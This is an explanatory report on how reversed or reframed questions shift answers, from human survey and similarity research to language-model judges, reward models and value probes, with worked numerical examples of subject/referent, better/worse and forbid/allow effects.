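# How reversing or reframing a question changes elicited values and model-graded judgments

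## How values are elicited, and how a question can be reversed

A language model can answer "yes" when asked whether a response is toxic and then, in a separate request, answer "yes" when asked whether the same response is non-toxic. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, put pairs of opposite questions to fourteen models, and all fourteen contradicted themselves on some pairs. People also give incompatible answers when a survey or an experiment reverses a question, and psychologists and survey researchers were studying this long before chatbots existed. The effect is now a practical problem for AI because developers and researchers use short questions like these to find out what an AI system values, to grade its output and to produce training data.

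### What rests on a short answer

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. A chatbot is a language model trained further to reply to users. Finding out whether one version of a chatbot replies better than another requires comparing many replies, and people are slow and expensive raters. Song, Zheng and Luo (2025), in *GRP*, give this as the reason language models now commonly replace human raters. A language model that grades or compares outputs, usually those of other models, is called a *model judge*.

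Developers also use the same comparisons to train chatbots. A *preference dataset* is a collection of judgments about which of two responses is better. Developers use it to train a *reward model*, which gives any reply a numerical score, and then adjust the chatbot so that its replies score higher. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, and *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods* (2025) describes human preference labels as central to it. A language model can also make the judgments. One of the reward models in *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is a language model that compares a new reply with a high-quality reference answer and decides which is better for the user. A bias in how that model answers "which is better?" can then affect the behaviour of the model being trained.

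A *value probe* is a question or set of questions meant to reveal what a person or model values. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, gave ten models twenty moral dilemmas and asked, among other things, whether the model approved of a given course of action. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) uses another kind of probe, in which a model compares items two at a time. Each pair can appear in either order, so N items give N(N − 1) questions. A perfectly consistent model's answers would all fit one ranking from best to worst.

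Judges and probes use two formats. In a *single-item* judgment, the respondent sees one reply and scores it or answers yes or no about it. In a *pairwise* judgment, the respondent sees two replies and picks one. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, used a score from 1 to 7 for the single-item format and a choice of A, B or tie for the pairwise one. According to *RealMath-Eval* (2026), preference collection relies mainly on pairs, while single scores matter where a judgment has to stand on its own, as in marking a student's work. The two formats can disagree even when no question is reversed. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) had model judges score each answer twice, averaged the scores, and found that the higher-scoring answer very often did not win the head-to-head comparison.

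### Five reversals

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to text a flatmate who owes them £80. In reply A, the chatbot suggests "You owe me £80. Pay me by Friday." In reply B, it suggests "Could you send me the £80 when you get a chance? No rush." An evaluator can reverse a question about these replies in five ways.

| Reversal | Question | Reversed question |
|---|---|---|
| Subject and referent | Is Reply A better than Reply B? | Is Reply B better than Reply A? |
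| Better and worse | Which reply is better? | Which reply is worse? |
| Property and negation | Is Reply A rude? | Is Reply A not rude? |
| Approve and oppose | Do you approve of sending Reply A? | Do you oppose sending Reply A? |
| Choosing and rejecting | Which reply should the user send? | Which reply should the user discard? |

Each row is a *reversed pair*, two questions on the same content whose answers should be complements, so one settled view determines both answers. The last four rows change the *question polarity*, meaning which of two opposite poles the question asks about. The first row keeps the pole ("better") and changes the *direction of comparison*, meaning which item is the subject and which is the referent, the item it is compared with. Making both changes cancels the reversal, so "Is Reply B worse than Reply A?" should get the same answer as "Is Reply A better than Reply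 B?".

Language models sometimes make only one of those two changes. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) reports cases in which a model was asked how A relates to B, worked through B before A, and then swapped the names in its final answer without reversing the relation.

Reversing a question from better to worse requires attention to the answer code as well as the wording. In Song and colleagues' prompts, a judge that favours A prints "A>B" under both questions, because the code means "Assistant A is better" in one prompt and "Assistant B is worse" in the other. If the prompt instead asks for the letter of the worse reply, the same judge has to change its answer from A to B. This second format exposes a *naming tendency*, a habit of naming the same option whether the question asks for the better or the worse. In the first format, a judge that habitually prints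 one code would look consistent, at least until the two replies swapped places, as they do in Song and colleagues' procedure.

A question about a single item can be reversed by negating a property or by replacing approval with opposition. "Not rude" means the absence of rudeness, whereas opposing something means holding a position of one's own. Huang's approve and oppose prompts are identical except for the verb, so no other difference in wording affects the comparison. Choosing and rejecting concern what happens to the replies, so a respondent could think A is better written and still discard it because the flatmate is touchy.

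### Changes that call for the same answer

*Framing* is any change in the wording or layout of a question that leaves the facts and the options the same. Polarity is one kind of framing. A consistent respondent must give the opposite answer when a question is reversed, but the same answer under most other kinds of framing.

The best-known examples describe an outcome as a gain or as a loss. Tversky and Kahneman, in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986), recount a study in which some respondents read that 90 of 100 surgery patients live through the post-operative period, and others read that 10 of 100 die. Both groups chose between surgery and radiation, and more respondents chose radiation under the mortality wording. Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, found a similar shift in all six models. When the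 models had no further information to consult, loss wording reduced the proportion of safe choices by 27 to 79 percentage points, depending on the model. These inconsistencies are large, but the question itself ("which do you choose?") is not reversed in either study.

Paraphrasing a question is a milder change than reversing it. *JudgeSense* (2026) contains five versions of the pairwise question, among them "which response is of higher quality?" and "pick the stronger response". A respondent who always answers "A" passes any paraphrase test but fails when asked first which response is better and then which is worse, so stability under paraphrase is poor evidence of consistency under reversal. In *Prompt-Reverse Inconsistency*, Ahn and Yin (2025) found that Llama-3 and Falcon varied little when a question was repeated or reworded, yet contradicted themselves heavily when asked for the incorrect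 answers instead of the correct ones. Chance variation needs a separate check, the *repeat baseline*, which is how often a respondent gives the same answer when asked the identical question again.

Changing the printed order changes only the positions of the options. In an example from *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), the task is to give two rhymes for "Moon", and the answer "Soon, Loon" appears as Response A in one ordering and Response B in the other. A consistent judge prefers the same answer both times, so the letter it picks changes. *Position pull* is a tendency to pick an option because of where it appears on the page. Changing the labels is a separate operation, such as replacing "yes" and "no" with the letters A and B as the permitted answers.

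As Huang points out, a yes/no answer combines the verdict, the answer word and the word's printed position, so any of them may be responsible when reversing the question moves the answer in an unexpected way. *Word pull* is a tendency toward "yes" or "no" that remains when printed order is balanced. *Verdict attachment* is a preference for giving the affirmative verdict that remains when words, labels and order are all balanced. Survey researchers have an older and broader term, *acquiescence*, for a tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says. Evaluators try to separate all of these from the *stance*, which is the view on the content itself apart from the form of the answer. Their main tool is a *balanced design*, in which each pole, order and label appears equally often so that these tendencies can cancel out or be estimated.

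Leading context is a different kind of change because it adds a claim to the question, as in "Most people find Reply A rude. Is it rude?" A respondent who moves toward "yes" may be giving in to pressure, or may reasonably be treating other people's reactions as evidence of rudeness. The answers with and without the context don't have to match, because the respondent has different information in each case.

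### When one view fixes both answers

The demand for consistency comes from the theory of rational choice. Tversky and Kahneman call it invariance, meaning that a person should prefer the same option under any equivalent description of the problem. In *The construction of preference*, Slovic uses the term procedure invariance for the related demand that equivalent methods of asking produce the same ordering of the options. The invariance condition for reversed pairs is narrower. The respondent's settled view must determine the answers to both questions, and those answers must be opposite.

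For yes/no questions, the condition is that *p* + *q* = 1, where *p* is the probability of answering "yes" to the question and *q* is the probability of answering "yes" to its reverse. If the respondent has a firm view, one probability is 1 and the other is 0. For comparisons, the corresponding measure is *negation invariance*, the share of comparisons in which a judge reverses its answer when the relation in the question is reversed.

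Whether a pair of questions can be treated this way depends on its logic. Two statements are contradictories if exactly one of them must be true, and contraries if they cannot both be true but can both be false. Only contradictories are strict complements. "Which of these answers are correct?" and "which are incorrect?" are strict complements for any number of options, since each option belongs on exactly one list. Ahn and Yin gave GPT-4 an arithmetic problem with five options, A to E. GPT-4 named C as the correct answer, but named C, D and E as the incorrect ones when the question was reversed. Option C is on both lists and A and B are on neither, so the answers are inconsistent under any reading of the questions.

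Someone who finds the two text messages equally good has a settled view, but that view doesn't determine their answer when they must choose A or B. If they pick at random, they will name the same message as both better and worse half the time. This isn't an error of judgment, and their answers still satisfy the condition on average because each probability is one half. Huang makes the same point about indifference between approving and opposing, which adds disagreement to individual pairs but doesn't change the measured bias. A steady lean toward naming A under both questions would violate the condition.

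Allowing the answer "tie" fixes the logical problem, since a tie remains a tie when the question is reversed, but model judges seldom choose it. Tripathi and colleagues gave four judges pairs of replies that followed every formatting instruction equally well, and told them to consider only the formatting. The judges declared a tie in 2 to 7 percent of pairs, although they gave both replies the same score in 85 to 93 percent of cases when scoring them separately. "Better" and "worse" are therefore strict complements when one reply really is better. When the replies are nearly equal, a contradiction between the two answers is weak evidence of anything unless it recurs in one direction.

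Swapping the subject and referent of a yes/no question turns "Is A better than B?" into "Is B better than A?". The two claims are contraries, meaning they can both be false but can't both be true. If the replies are equally good, the right answer to both questions is "no". Answering "yes" to both is the only combination that is wrong however the replies compare.

"Approve" and "oppose" also leave room for indifference, which is harder to rule out here. Huang calls the two "intended complements" and acknowledges that this is an assumption, because forced yes/no answers cannot fully separate a neutral respondent from an inconsistent one, or from one who reads "oppose" as requiring a stronger conviction than "do not approve". In support of the assumption, Huang reports that 97.5 percent of the models' free-text responses committed to one course of action. This is limited support, because at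 least one of the free-text prompts told the model that it must decide, and a person who must decide can pick a course of action while neither approving of it nor opposing it.

"Good" and "not good" are contradictories, whereas something mediocre can be neither "good" nor "bad". The negations in Hwang and colleagues' prompts vary in how strictly they are opposites. "Truthful" and "not truthful" are formally strict opposites, as are "toxic" and "non-toxic", but a reader may think a mildly sneering comment is neither bad enough to call "toxic" nor clean enough to call "non-toxic". The pair is strict only if the respondent uses the same threshold for both words. For responses that might help a user do something prohibited, the prompts contrast *providing* concrete guidance with *avoiding* it, and "avoid" suggests some intention, unlike "not provide". English grammar can also make the reply to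 a negated question ambiguous, since "yes" in reply to "is the answer not truthful?" can mean that it is truthful or that it is not.

When exactly one of two options must be rejected, choosing one is logically equivalent to rejecting the other, but people do not always answer the two questions consistently. Shafir and Cheek (2024), in *Choosing, rejecting, and closely replicating, 30 years later*, asked some participants which of two parents should have sole custody of a child and asked others which parent should be denied it. In the first group, 71 percent awarded custody to the parent with more pronounced strengths and weaknesses, and in the second, 57 percent denied that same parent custody. These figures total 128 percent, whereas complementary answers would total 100. With three options, or when both can be kept, the equivalence no longer holds, because not choosing an option is different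 from rejecting it.

Survey respondents have often been more willing to say that they would "not allow" something than that they would "forbid" it, although the two are equivalent for an authority that must either permit a speech or prevent it. Under Tversky and Kahneman's version of invariance, answering the two wordings differently is inconsistent only if the respondent would, on reflection, accept that they describe the same problem. Someone who thinks that forbidding takes a deliberate act, while not allowing may be mere inaction, has answered two different questions.

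## Reversed comparisons in human judgment

Wänke, Schwarz and Noelle-Neumann (1995), in *Asking comparative questions*, asked some survey respondents to compare traffic with industry as a source of air pollution, and asked others to compare industry with traffic. In the first group, 45 percent blamed traffic more, compared with 24 percent in the second. Both groups judged the same two sources, so apart from sampling error, the difference of 21 percentage points must come from the wording. The paper reports four studies with 118 students and 617 adults. The studies and the explanation of their results both draw on earlier research into how people judge similarity.

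### Swapping the subject and the referent

Wänke (1993), in *Die Vergleichsrichtung bestimmt das Ergebnis von Vergleichsurteilen* ("the direction of comparison determines the result of comparative judgments"), gives figures for four more reversals. Each row of the table shows the percentages for one answer in both directions of comparison. If views were settled, the two percentages in each row would be the same.

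| Answer | First-named item is the subject | First-named item is the referent |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic pollutes more than industry | 45% | 24% |
| US foreign policy is morally better than Soviet policy | 23% | 8% |
| Newspaper coverage is better than television coverage | 32% | 23% |
| Female teachers are more understanding than male teachers | 41% | 9% |
| Tennis is more exciting than soccer | 35% | 77% |

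These figures vary in reliability. The foreign-policy item comes from the Allensbach institute, a German polling organisation, and Wänke cautions that something besides the direction of comparison may have contributed to the gap. The newspaper item comes from 415 households in Mannheim. If half of them received each wording, the nine-point gap is about twice its standard error, so it is probably real but its size is uncertain. The teacher and tennis items have the largest gaps and the smallest sample, 30 students in all, so one changed answer would move a percentage by about seven points.

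Acquiescence can't explain the students' answers, because they could choose between "more" and "less" and had no statement to agree with. A preference for the word "more" doesn't explain them either, because it would favour the subject every time. Female teachers did better as the subject, but tennis did much worse.

Swapping the two items in a comparison doesn't always change which one is rated higher. In *Comparative judgements* (1992), a working paper on the same line of experiments, students rated the quality of life higher in Denmark than in Greece under both wordings, but the margin was wider when they compared Greece with Denmark.

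### Why the subject carries more weight

The explanation comes from Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*. Psychologists had usually modelled similarity as closeness in space, and the distance from a to b is the same as the distance from b to a. Tversky replaced the distances with lists of features. Let A be the set of features of object a, and B the set of features of object b. The *contrast model* then gives the similarity of a to b as

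S(a, b) = θ·f(A ∩ B) − α·f(A − B) − β·f(B − A)

Here A ∩ B contains the features that both objects have, A − B contains those that only a has, and B − A contains those that only b has. The function f measures how prominent a set of features is. The weights θ, α and β depend on the task and are never negative, so shared features raise similarity and distinctive features lower it.

In "how similar is a to b?", a is the subject and b is the referent. Tversky's *focusing hypothesis* is that people concentrate on the subject, so its distinctive features weigh more than the referent's (α > β). Reversing the question exchanges the two weights. Subtracting one similarity from the other gives

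S(a, b) − S(b, a) = (α − β) × [f(B − A) − f(A − B)]

If α is greater than β, a is judged more similar to b than b is to a whenever b's distinctive features are more prominent than a's. The two judgments agree if the distinctive features of both objects are equally prominent, or if α and β are equal. Tversky expects the weights to be equal when the question is "how similar are a and b to each other?".

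Tversky and Gati's *Studies of Similarity* (1978) uses a toy train and a real train to illustrate how reversing a comparison can change judged similarity. Suppose, with numbers invented for this report, that the trains share four features, the toy has one feature of its own, and the real train has five. Each feature counts as 1, and the weights are θ = 1 for shared features, α = 0.6 for the subject's own features, and β = 0.2 for the other train's own features. The similarity of the toy to the real train is 4 − 0.6 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = 2.4. The similarity of the real train to the toy is 4 − 0.6 × 5 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.8. The second score is lower because the real train's five extra features are weighted at 0.6 when it is the subject, compared with 0.2 when the toy is.

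To test the prediction, Tversky and Gati paired 21 better-known countries with less well-known ones and had two groups of 77 students rate the similarity of each pair from 1 to 20. For example, one group rated how similar China was to North Korea, and the other rated how similar North Korea was to China. Ratings averaged 0.42 points higher when the less well-known country was compared to the better-known one. This difference is statistically reliable but small, and some pairs, such as Japan and the Philippines, showed a slight difference in the opposite direction. The students had a much stronger preference about which country to name first. When choosing between two sentences, 66 of 69 preferred "North Korea is similar to Red China" to the reverse.

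Psychologists had often attributed such asymmetries to a habit of giving some responses more readily than others. Tversky and Yoav Cohen tried to rule this out with a task that allowed only two responses, "same" and "different". They flashed pairs of block letters on a noisy screen, and one letter in each pair was a known standard. Participants mistakenly said "same" in 17.1 percent of trials when the standard contained the other letter, as E contains F, and in 12.4 percent when the other letter contained the standard. Both cases offered the same two responses, so a habitual preference for one of them would not produce the difference.

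### From similarity to preference

Distinctive features always reduce similarity in Tversky's model, but in a judgment of quality they can count for or against an item. Wänke applies the model to the newspaper question as follows. Someone who compares newspapers with television starts from what newspapers are known for, such as thoroughness and a range of authors, and checks how television does on those points. Television's own strength, its pictures, gets less attention than it would if the question were reversed.

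A simple calculation shows how this can reverse a preference. Suppose newspapers and television each have three strengths that the other lacks. Each strength counts as 1 if it belongs to the subject and 0.5 if it belongs to the referent. Comparing newspapers with television gives newspapers a lead of 3 − 1.5 = 1.5, and comparing television with newspapers gives television the same lead. If the six features are weaknesses, the signs change and the subject loses by 1.5.

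The direction of the effect should therefore depend on whether the subject's distinctive features are good or bad. Because nobody recorded which features the survey respondents had in mind, the account fits the finding that female teachers gained from being the subject and tennis lost from it, but it would have fit the opposite results equally well.

Wänke's laboratory experiments are a proper test because they used unfamiliar items and supplied the features. Participants read descriptions of two clothing shops and compared them on an 11-point scale, with high numbers favouring shop A. When the descriptions were mostly positive, A scored 6.2 as the subject and 4.8 as the referent. When they were mostly negative, A scored 5.5 as the subject and 6.1 as the referent. The effect reversed as predicted, although the subject's disadvantage was less than half the size of its advantage.

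*Comparative judgements* describes another experiment, in which participants compared two candidates for an executive post. Candidate A had five positive attributes and two neutral ones, and candidate B had three positive and four neutral. Participants who compared A with B preferred A, but those who compared B with A rated the two as equally qualified.

Respondents who think harder about a comparison should be more likely to also consider the referent's own features. *Comparative judgements* tested this with 47 students. Half were told that accurate judgments predict social success, and the direction of comparison influenced their ratings much less than it influenced those of students who believed the task was a pilot. Tiredness seems to have the opposite effect. Wänke had participants compare two felt-tip pens with mostly good features, either at the start of a questionnaire or near the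 end of one lasting about twenty minutes. At the start, pen A scored 7.9 as the subject and 7.3 as the referent, not a significant difference. Near the end, the scores were 6.9 and 5.3. The effect also appeared when participants could see both lists of features while comparing the items, so forgetting is not the whole explanation.

### Direction of comparison and word order

Most questions name the subject first, so it is unclear whether respondents favour the subject or whatever they read first. The question "Compared with industry, is traffic the larger source of pollution?" separates the two, because traffic is still the subject but comes after the referent, industry. Wänke (1996), in *Comparative judgments as a function of the direction of comparison*, varied direction and word order independently. Word order had no systematic effect, and the effect of direction remained even when the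 referent came first, so position alone does not explain it in people.

Wänke argues that an undirected question such as "compare BMW and Mercedes" mostly conceals the problem, because respondents will still start from one of the cars, probably the more familiar one, and the researcher won't know which. The answer options also need a grammatical subject. "Frankfurt is larger" and "Heidelberg is smaller" describe the same difference in size, but each has a different city as its subject. In the tennis item, the answer options set the direction.

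Reversing both the items and the pole of a comparison changes its subject. "Is A better than B?" becomes "Is B worse than A?", which is equivalent but has B as its subject instead of A. The feature-matching account predicts that people may answer the two questions differently, so evaluators should test whether a respondent's answers agree, not assume it when scoring them.

Wänke also objects to giving each wording to half the respondents and averaging the results. For tennis and soccer, the average would suggest that people find the sports about equally exciting, although each half of the sample had a clear favourite. The objection is sound if the researcher publishes only the average, but publishing the two halves separately shows how much the answer depends on the direction of the comparison. Wänke recommends varying the direction in pretests for this purpose, then choosing the direction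 that matches the decision at hand for the main survey. A company thinking of replacing a product should ask how the new version compares with the old one, since customers will never face the opposite comparison once the old one is gone. On this view, respondents perform a different task under each wording, so different answers need not be a mistake.

### Opposite adjectives

Ratings of similarity usually fall as ratings of difference rise. When Tversky and Gati collected both kinds of rating for 21 pairs of countries, the correlation was −0.98. But they also made the two questions conflict, using twenty sets that each contained a pair of well-known countries and a pair of less familiar ones. One group of 30 students chose the more similar pair in each set, and another group of 30 chose the more different pair.

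One group chose the more similar of two pairs of countries, and another chose the more different. The percentages choosing the better-known pair in the two groups added up to 113.5 on average instead of 100, and the total was above 100 in 14 of the 20 sets. Given West and East Germany or Ceylon and Nepal, 66.7 percent of the first group chose the two Germanys as more similar, and 70 percent of the second chose them as more different. But five sets fell below 100, including one at 76.7 (Norway and Denmark against Indonesia and the Philippines), so familiarity doesn't always raise the total.

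Tversky and Gati explain this result by proposing that people give more weight to shared features when they judge similarity, and to distinctive features when they judge difference. Students knew a lot about the two Germanys, so they could think of many shared features and many distinctive ones. Suppose a familiar pair has six shared and six distinctive features, while an obscure pair has two shared and three distinctive. If shared features count double in a judgment of similarity, the familiar pair scores 2 × 6 − 6 = 6 and the obscure pair 2 × 2 − 3 = 1. If shared features count half in a judgment of difference, the familiar pair scores 6 − 6/2 = 3 and the obscure pair 3 − 2/2 = 2, so the familiar pair is judged both more similar and more different.

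Comparisons between people show a similar pattern. Shafir and Cheek describe a 1999 experiment by Downs and Shafir in which Americans decided which of two public figures an adjective fitted better. Sixty-one percent said Ronald Reagan was more confident than the British prime minister John Major, and 71 percent said Reagan was more insecure. These add up to 132 percent, but would add up to 100 if people treated the adjectives as strict opposites. The total for the television host David Letterman, compared with Kathie Lee Gifford, was 139 percent. Participants tended to pick the person they knew more about for both adjectives, which is a naming tendency. Some of the excess may arise because a person can be confident in some settings and insecure in others, but that doesn't explain why it goes to the better-known person.

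An adjective can also carry an assumption about the thing it describes. "How short is she?" presupposes that she is short, but "How tall is she?" doesn't presuppose that she is tall. Comparatives often drop the assumption. For example, a man who is two metres tall can be shorter than his brother. "Worse" is less neutral than "shorter", because "Which reply is worse?" can suggest that neither reply is good. A respondent who accepts that suggestion may look for faults and so weigh different features from someone looking for strengths.

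### Choosing and rejecting

Eldar Shafir's *compatibility* account, proposed in 1993, holds that people give more weight to strengths when they choose an option and to weaknesses when they reject one. An option with many of both, which he called *enriched*, should then get more than its share of both choices and rejections. The *impoverished* alternative, which has few notable features, should get less.

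In his best-known test, participants imagined serving on a jury in a custody case. Parent A had average income, health and working hours, a reasonable rapport with the child and a relatively stable social life. Parent B had an above-average income and a very close relationship with the child, but also an extremely active social life, a lot of work-related travel and minor health problems. When asked which parent should receive sole custody, 64 percent chose B, and when asked which should be denied it, 55 percent also chose B. Across the two questions, the percentages add up to 119 for B and 81 for A.

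Weights like those in the earlier examples can reproduce the pattern. Suppose B has strengths worth 6 and weaknesses worth 4, and A has one strength and one weakness, each worth 1. If weaknesses count half when people choose, B scores 6 − 2 = 4 and A scores 0.5, so B wins custody. If strengths count half when people reject, B scores 3 − 4 = −1 and A scores −0.5, so B loses it.

The original findings have not replicated well. Many Labs 2, a 2018 project led by Richard Klein, gave the custody problem to thousands of people in several countries and did not find the effect. Chandrashekar, Weber and colleagues, in *Accentuation and compatibility* (2021), repeated a series of Shafir's problems with the original materials and found no consistent support for the original findings. Shafir and Cheek also ran the original custody problem in 2021 and did not find the effect.

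Shafir and Cheek blame the materials. They had people rate each attribute from −5 to 5 and found that parent A was no longer neutral. "Average working hours" scored about 2.0, "reasonable rapport with the child" 2.4 and "relatively stable social life" 2.6. A's five attributes add up to about 10 points, compared with 7 for B's two clear strengths. If the ratings can be added this way, A now had more in their favour than B, and the theory no longer made a clear prediction.

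They then wrote two new versions and preregistered the tests, recording their plans in advance. The first, with 552 participants, used mostly new attributes and produced the 128 percent total mentioned earlier. The second, with 564 participants, left parent B exactly as in 1993 and replaced three of A's attributes. There, 67 percent awarded custody to B and 52 percent denied it to B, a total of 119 percent. The effect returned when only A changed, which supports the explanation that A had become too attractive. But the attribute ratings from the original research are lost, so nobody can directly check whether opinions of these attributes have changed since then. The successful versions also come from the researcher who made the original finding, and no independent team has yet been credited with the same result using updated materials.

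A total above 100 doesn't establish the compatibility account on its own, either. Suppose most people prefer B, but some of those asked to deny custody answer carelessly. Random answers pull the share denying B up toward 50 percent, which pushes B's total above 100 unless people are equally careless when awarding custody. Shafir and Cheek accept that simple response errors play a significant part. Douglas Wedell's rival explanation, *accentuation*, would also push the total above 100. He argued in 1997 that people feel more need to justify a choice than a rejection, and so exaggerate the differences between the options when choosing. The better-liked option would then win by a wide margin among people asked to choose, but escape rejection by a narrow margin among people asked to reject.

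Neither explanation predicts that a majority will reject the option that a majority chooses, unless most of the people denying custody misread the question. The share denying custody to B is therefore more informative than the total. That share was 55 percent of roughly 85 people in 1993 and 52 percent of 283 people in the second new version, both within sampling error of an even split. Only the first new version's share, 57 percent of 280 people, is more than two standard errors above one half.

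## Reversed statements in human surveys

The American survey researchers Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked some people whether they agreed that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime and lawlessness. They asked a comparable group whether social conditions are more to blame than individuals. *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses* (Kalton and Schuman, 1982) reports that 59.6 percent agreed with the first statement, but only 43.2 percent disagreed with the second. The two figures should match, but most people in each group agreed with the statement they were given.

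The usual explanation for the gap is acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. But the second statement also swaps the subject and the referent, so part of the gap may come from the direction of comparison, as it did when people compared traffic with industry.

### What counts as acquiescence

A person who agrees with one statement may believe it, so evidence of acquiescence requires at least two statements. If everyone had settled views, the proportion who agree with a statement and the proportion who agree with its exact opposite would add up to 1. Acquiescence pushes the total above 1. In the crime experiment the total was 1.164, an excess of 16.4 percentage points.

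People who tick boxes at random agree with each statement half the time, so if the shares agreeing with a statement and with its reversal add up to 1, random answers don't change the total. People who overlook the word "not" in a reversed statement answer the original question again, which raises the total when most people agree with the original and lowers it when most disagree. Acquiescence raises the total in both cases, so statements that most people disagree with help to distinguish it from misreading.

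Persuasion is harder to rule out, since someone without an opinion might find either statement convincing. A persuaded person should still hold the new view when later asked about the issue in neutral terms, whereas an acquiescent person never formed one. Krosnick (1999), in *Survey Research*, describes a test in which people have nothing to be persuaded by. Researchers ask them to guess whether the experimenter has "agree" or "disagree" in mind, without showing them any questions. People guess "agree" much more often.

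Politeness can be a motive for acquiescence if the respondent would be equally polite about the opposite statement. Trying to please an interviewer whose opinion is obvious is different, because it increases agreement with one statement and reduces agreement with the other.

### How large the effect is

Krosnick estimates the average effect at about 10 percent. Across ten studies, 52 percent of people agreed with a statement and 42 percent disagreed with its opposite. Across seven other studies, 22 percent agreed with both a statement and its reversal, while 10 percent disagreed with both.

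These two results measure the same thing. Adding *p* and *q* counts people who agree with both statements twice, people who agree with one of them once, and people who disagree with both not at all. The amount by which the sum exceeds 1 is therefore the share who agree with both minus the share who disagree with both, which is 12 points in the seven studies and 10 in the other ten. This is the gap between the two wordings, so if the pull toward agreeing is equally strong under each, a single statement overstates agreement by about half that, or five to six points.

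Comparisons with forced-choice questions, where respondents choose between two stated views, suggest a larger error. Across eight studies, 14 percent more people agreed with a statement than chose the same view when they also saw the alternative. Acquiescence may not explain all of this difference. Kalton and Schuman note that spelling out an alternative often changes answers considerably, and that it can do this by introducing a new issue. Adding only "or oppose" to "do you favour" usually makes little difference.

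The effect of changing an agree/disagree statement into a forced choice seems to hold up over time. The General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, ran this experiment in 1974 with a statement about women in politics. *Replication of Two GSS Question Form Effect Experiments* (1988) reports that the original result generally held when the survey repeated the experiment in 1982.

Individual answers are less consistent than the averages suggest. In more than 40 studies, answers to opposite statements, such as "I enjoy socializing" and "I don't enjoy socializing", had an average correlation of only −0.22, when it should be strongly negative. Some of this weakness is ordinary unreliability, which researchers could measure by presenting the same statement twice.

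### Why people agree

Psychologists have mostly attributed acquiescence to personality, on the theory that agreeable people are more likely to agree with survey statements. The tendency is fairly stable over short periods, with a correlation of about 0.75 between measurements a month apart, but this falls to about 0.35 over four years. It also carries over only partly from one set of questions to another, with an average correlation of 0.34 for agree/disagree statements on different subjects and 0.16 for yes/no questions. A general disposition can therefore explain only part of the effect.

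Sociologists have proposed that people defer to researchers and interviewers of higher social status. Some studies find more acquiescence among people of lower status, but Krosnick counts just as many that do not.

Krosnick's own explanation is *satisficing*, or settling for an answer that is good enough. In the weaker form, respondents first look for reasons to agree, as people tend to do when they test a claim, and tire before they reach the reasons to disagree. In the stronger form, they skip the thinking and agree because it is easy and polite. In support of this account, acquiescence is more common when questions are difficult and when respondents are tired or have limited cognitive skills. It is also more common by telephone than face to face, perhaps because people feel less accountable on the phone.

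Satisficing does not easily explain why people who care little about a topic, or who hold their opinion without much confidence, are no more acquiescent than others, since they have the least reason to make an effort. The link between acquiescence and cognitive skills may also have another explanation, because people who struggle with a questionnaire are more likely to misunderstand a reversed statement. Satisficing still has the broadest support of the three explanations, but they are compatible, as the same respondent may be both tired and agreeable.

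Interviewers can encourage agreement even in cognitive interviews, where a researcher asks people how they understood a draft question. Conrad and colleagues found in *Acquiescence in Cognitive Interviews* that asking directly about particular interpretations can lead people, especially those who are younger or less educated, to affirm them.

### "Forbid" and "allow"

The best-known reversal in survey research produces the opposite of acquiescence. In 1941 Donald Rugg reported the results of asking some Americans whether the country should allow public speeches against democracy, and others whether it should forbid them. According to *Positive, negative, and bipolar questions* (Kamoen, Holleman and van den Bergh, 2013), the share who answered "no" to forbidding the speeches was 21 percentage points higher than the share who answered "yes" to allowing them. The two "yes" percentages therefore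 added up to 79 instead of 100.

Many researchers have repeated the experiment with other topics, and the size and even the direction of the gap have varied. Bregje Holleman combined the results in a meta-analysis and found that people generally say "no" to both questions too often. The average gap was large, but it varied so much that Kamoen and colleagues expect some new experiments to show a gap in the opposite direction.

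According to *It Depends How You Ask*, a Macmillan textbook figure on the study, Rugg suggested that "forbid" makes the threat to civil liberties more obvious. If so, the word itself might change what people think about. Hans-Jürgen Hippler and Norbert Schwarz offered another explanation in 1986. As Strack and Schwarz describe it in *Asking Questions*, many respondents would not actively oppose an activity but would not support it either, so they answer "no" to both questions.

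Suppose respondents place themselves on a scale from 0, strongly against permitting a speech, to 10, strongly in favour. They answer "yes, allow" only at 7 or above and "yes, forbid" only at 3 or below. If 30 percent say yes to allowing it and 49 percent say yes to forbidding it, the remaining 21 percent say no to both. This reproduces Rugg's gap without anyone changing their mind between the two questions.

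In *The Nature of the Forbid/Allow Asymmetry*, Holleman (1999) asked whether the gap arises when people work out their attitude or when they turn it into an answer. If "forbid" and "allow" bring different attitudes to mind, the two questions measure different things. If people have the same attitude but need a different degree of conviction to say "yes" to each question, both questions measure that attitude but separate "yes" from "no" at different points.

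*The meanings of 'yes' and 'no'* (Holleman, 2006) concludes that "forbid" and "allow" questions are equally valid, and that people translate similar attitudes into different answers depending on the wording. Ten experiments on what the answers mean to respondents showed that the extreme sound of "yes, forbid" and "yes, allow" explains only part of the difference. Answers to "allow" questions also have less clearly defined meanings, so these questions measure the attitude less uniformly.

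Most of the gap is therefore a difference in what "yes" and "no" mean in the two questions. A person can answer "no" to both without being inconsistent, because they may not endorse either policy. A researcher would be wrong to report everyone who answers "no" to "forbid" as a supporter of free speech. Comparing two groups, or the same population in different years, is safer as long as the wording stays the same and people keep using the answers in the same way.

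Acquiescence may still affect answers to these questions, because a single reversed pair shows only the net effect of acquiescence and the opposing tendency to say "no" to both. If acquiescence raised the two "yes" percentages by a combined 10 points, while 31 percent of people would otherwise say "no" to both, the shortfall would again be 21 points.

With other word pairs, researchers have more often found too much agreement. Kamoen and colleagues cite a 1967 study by O'Neill, who compared statements such as "advertising results in better products for the public" with versions that said "poorer products". For most statements, people were more likely to agree with the favourable version than to disagree with the unfavourable one.

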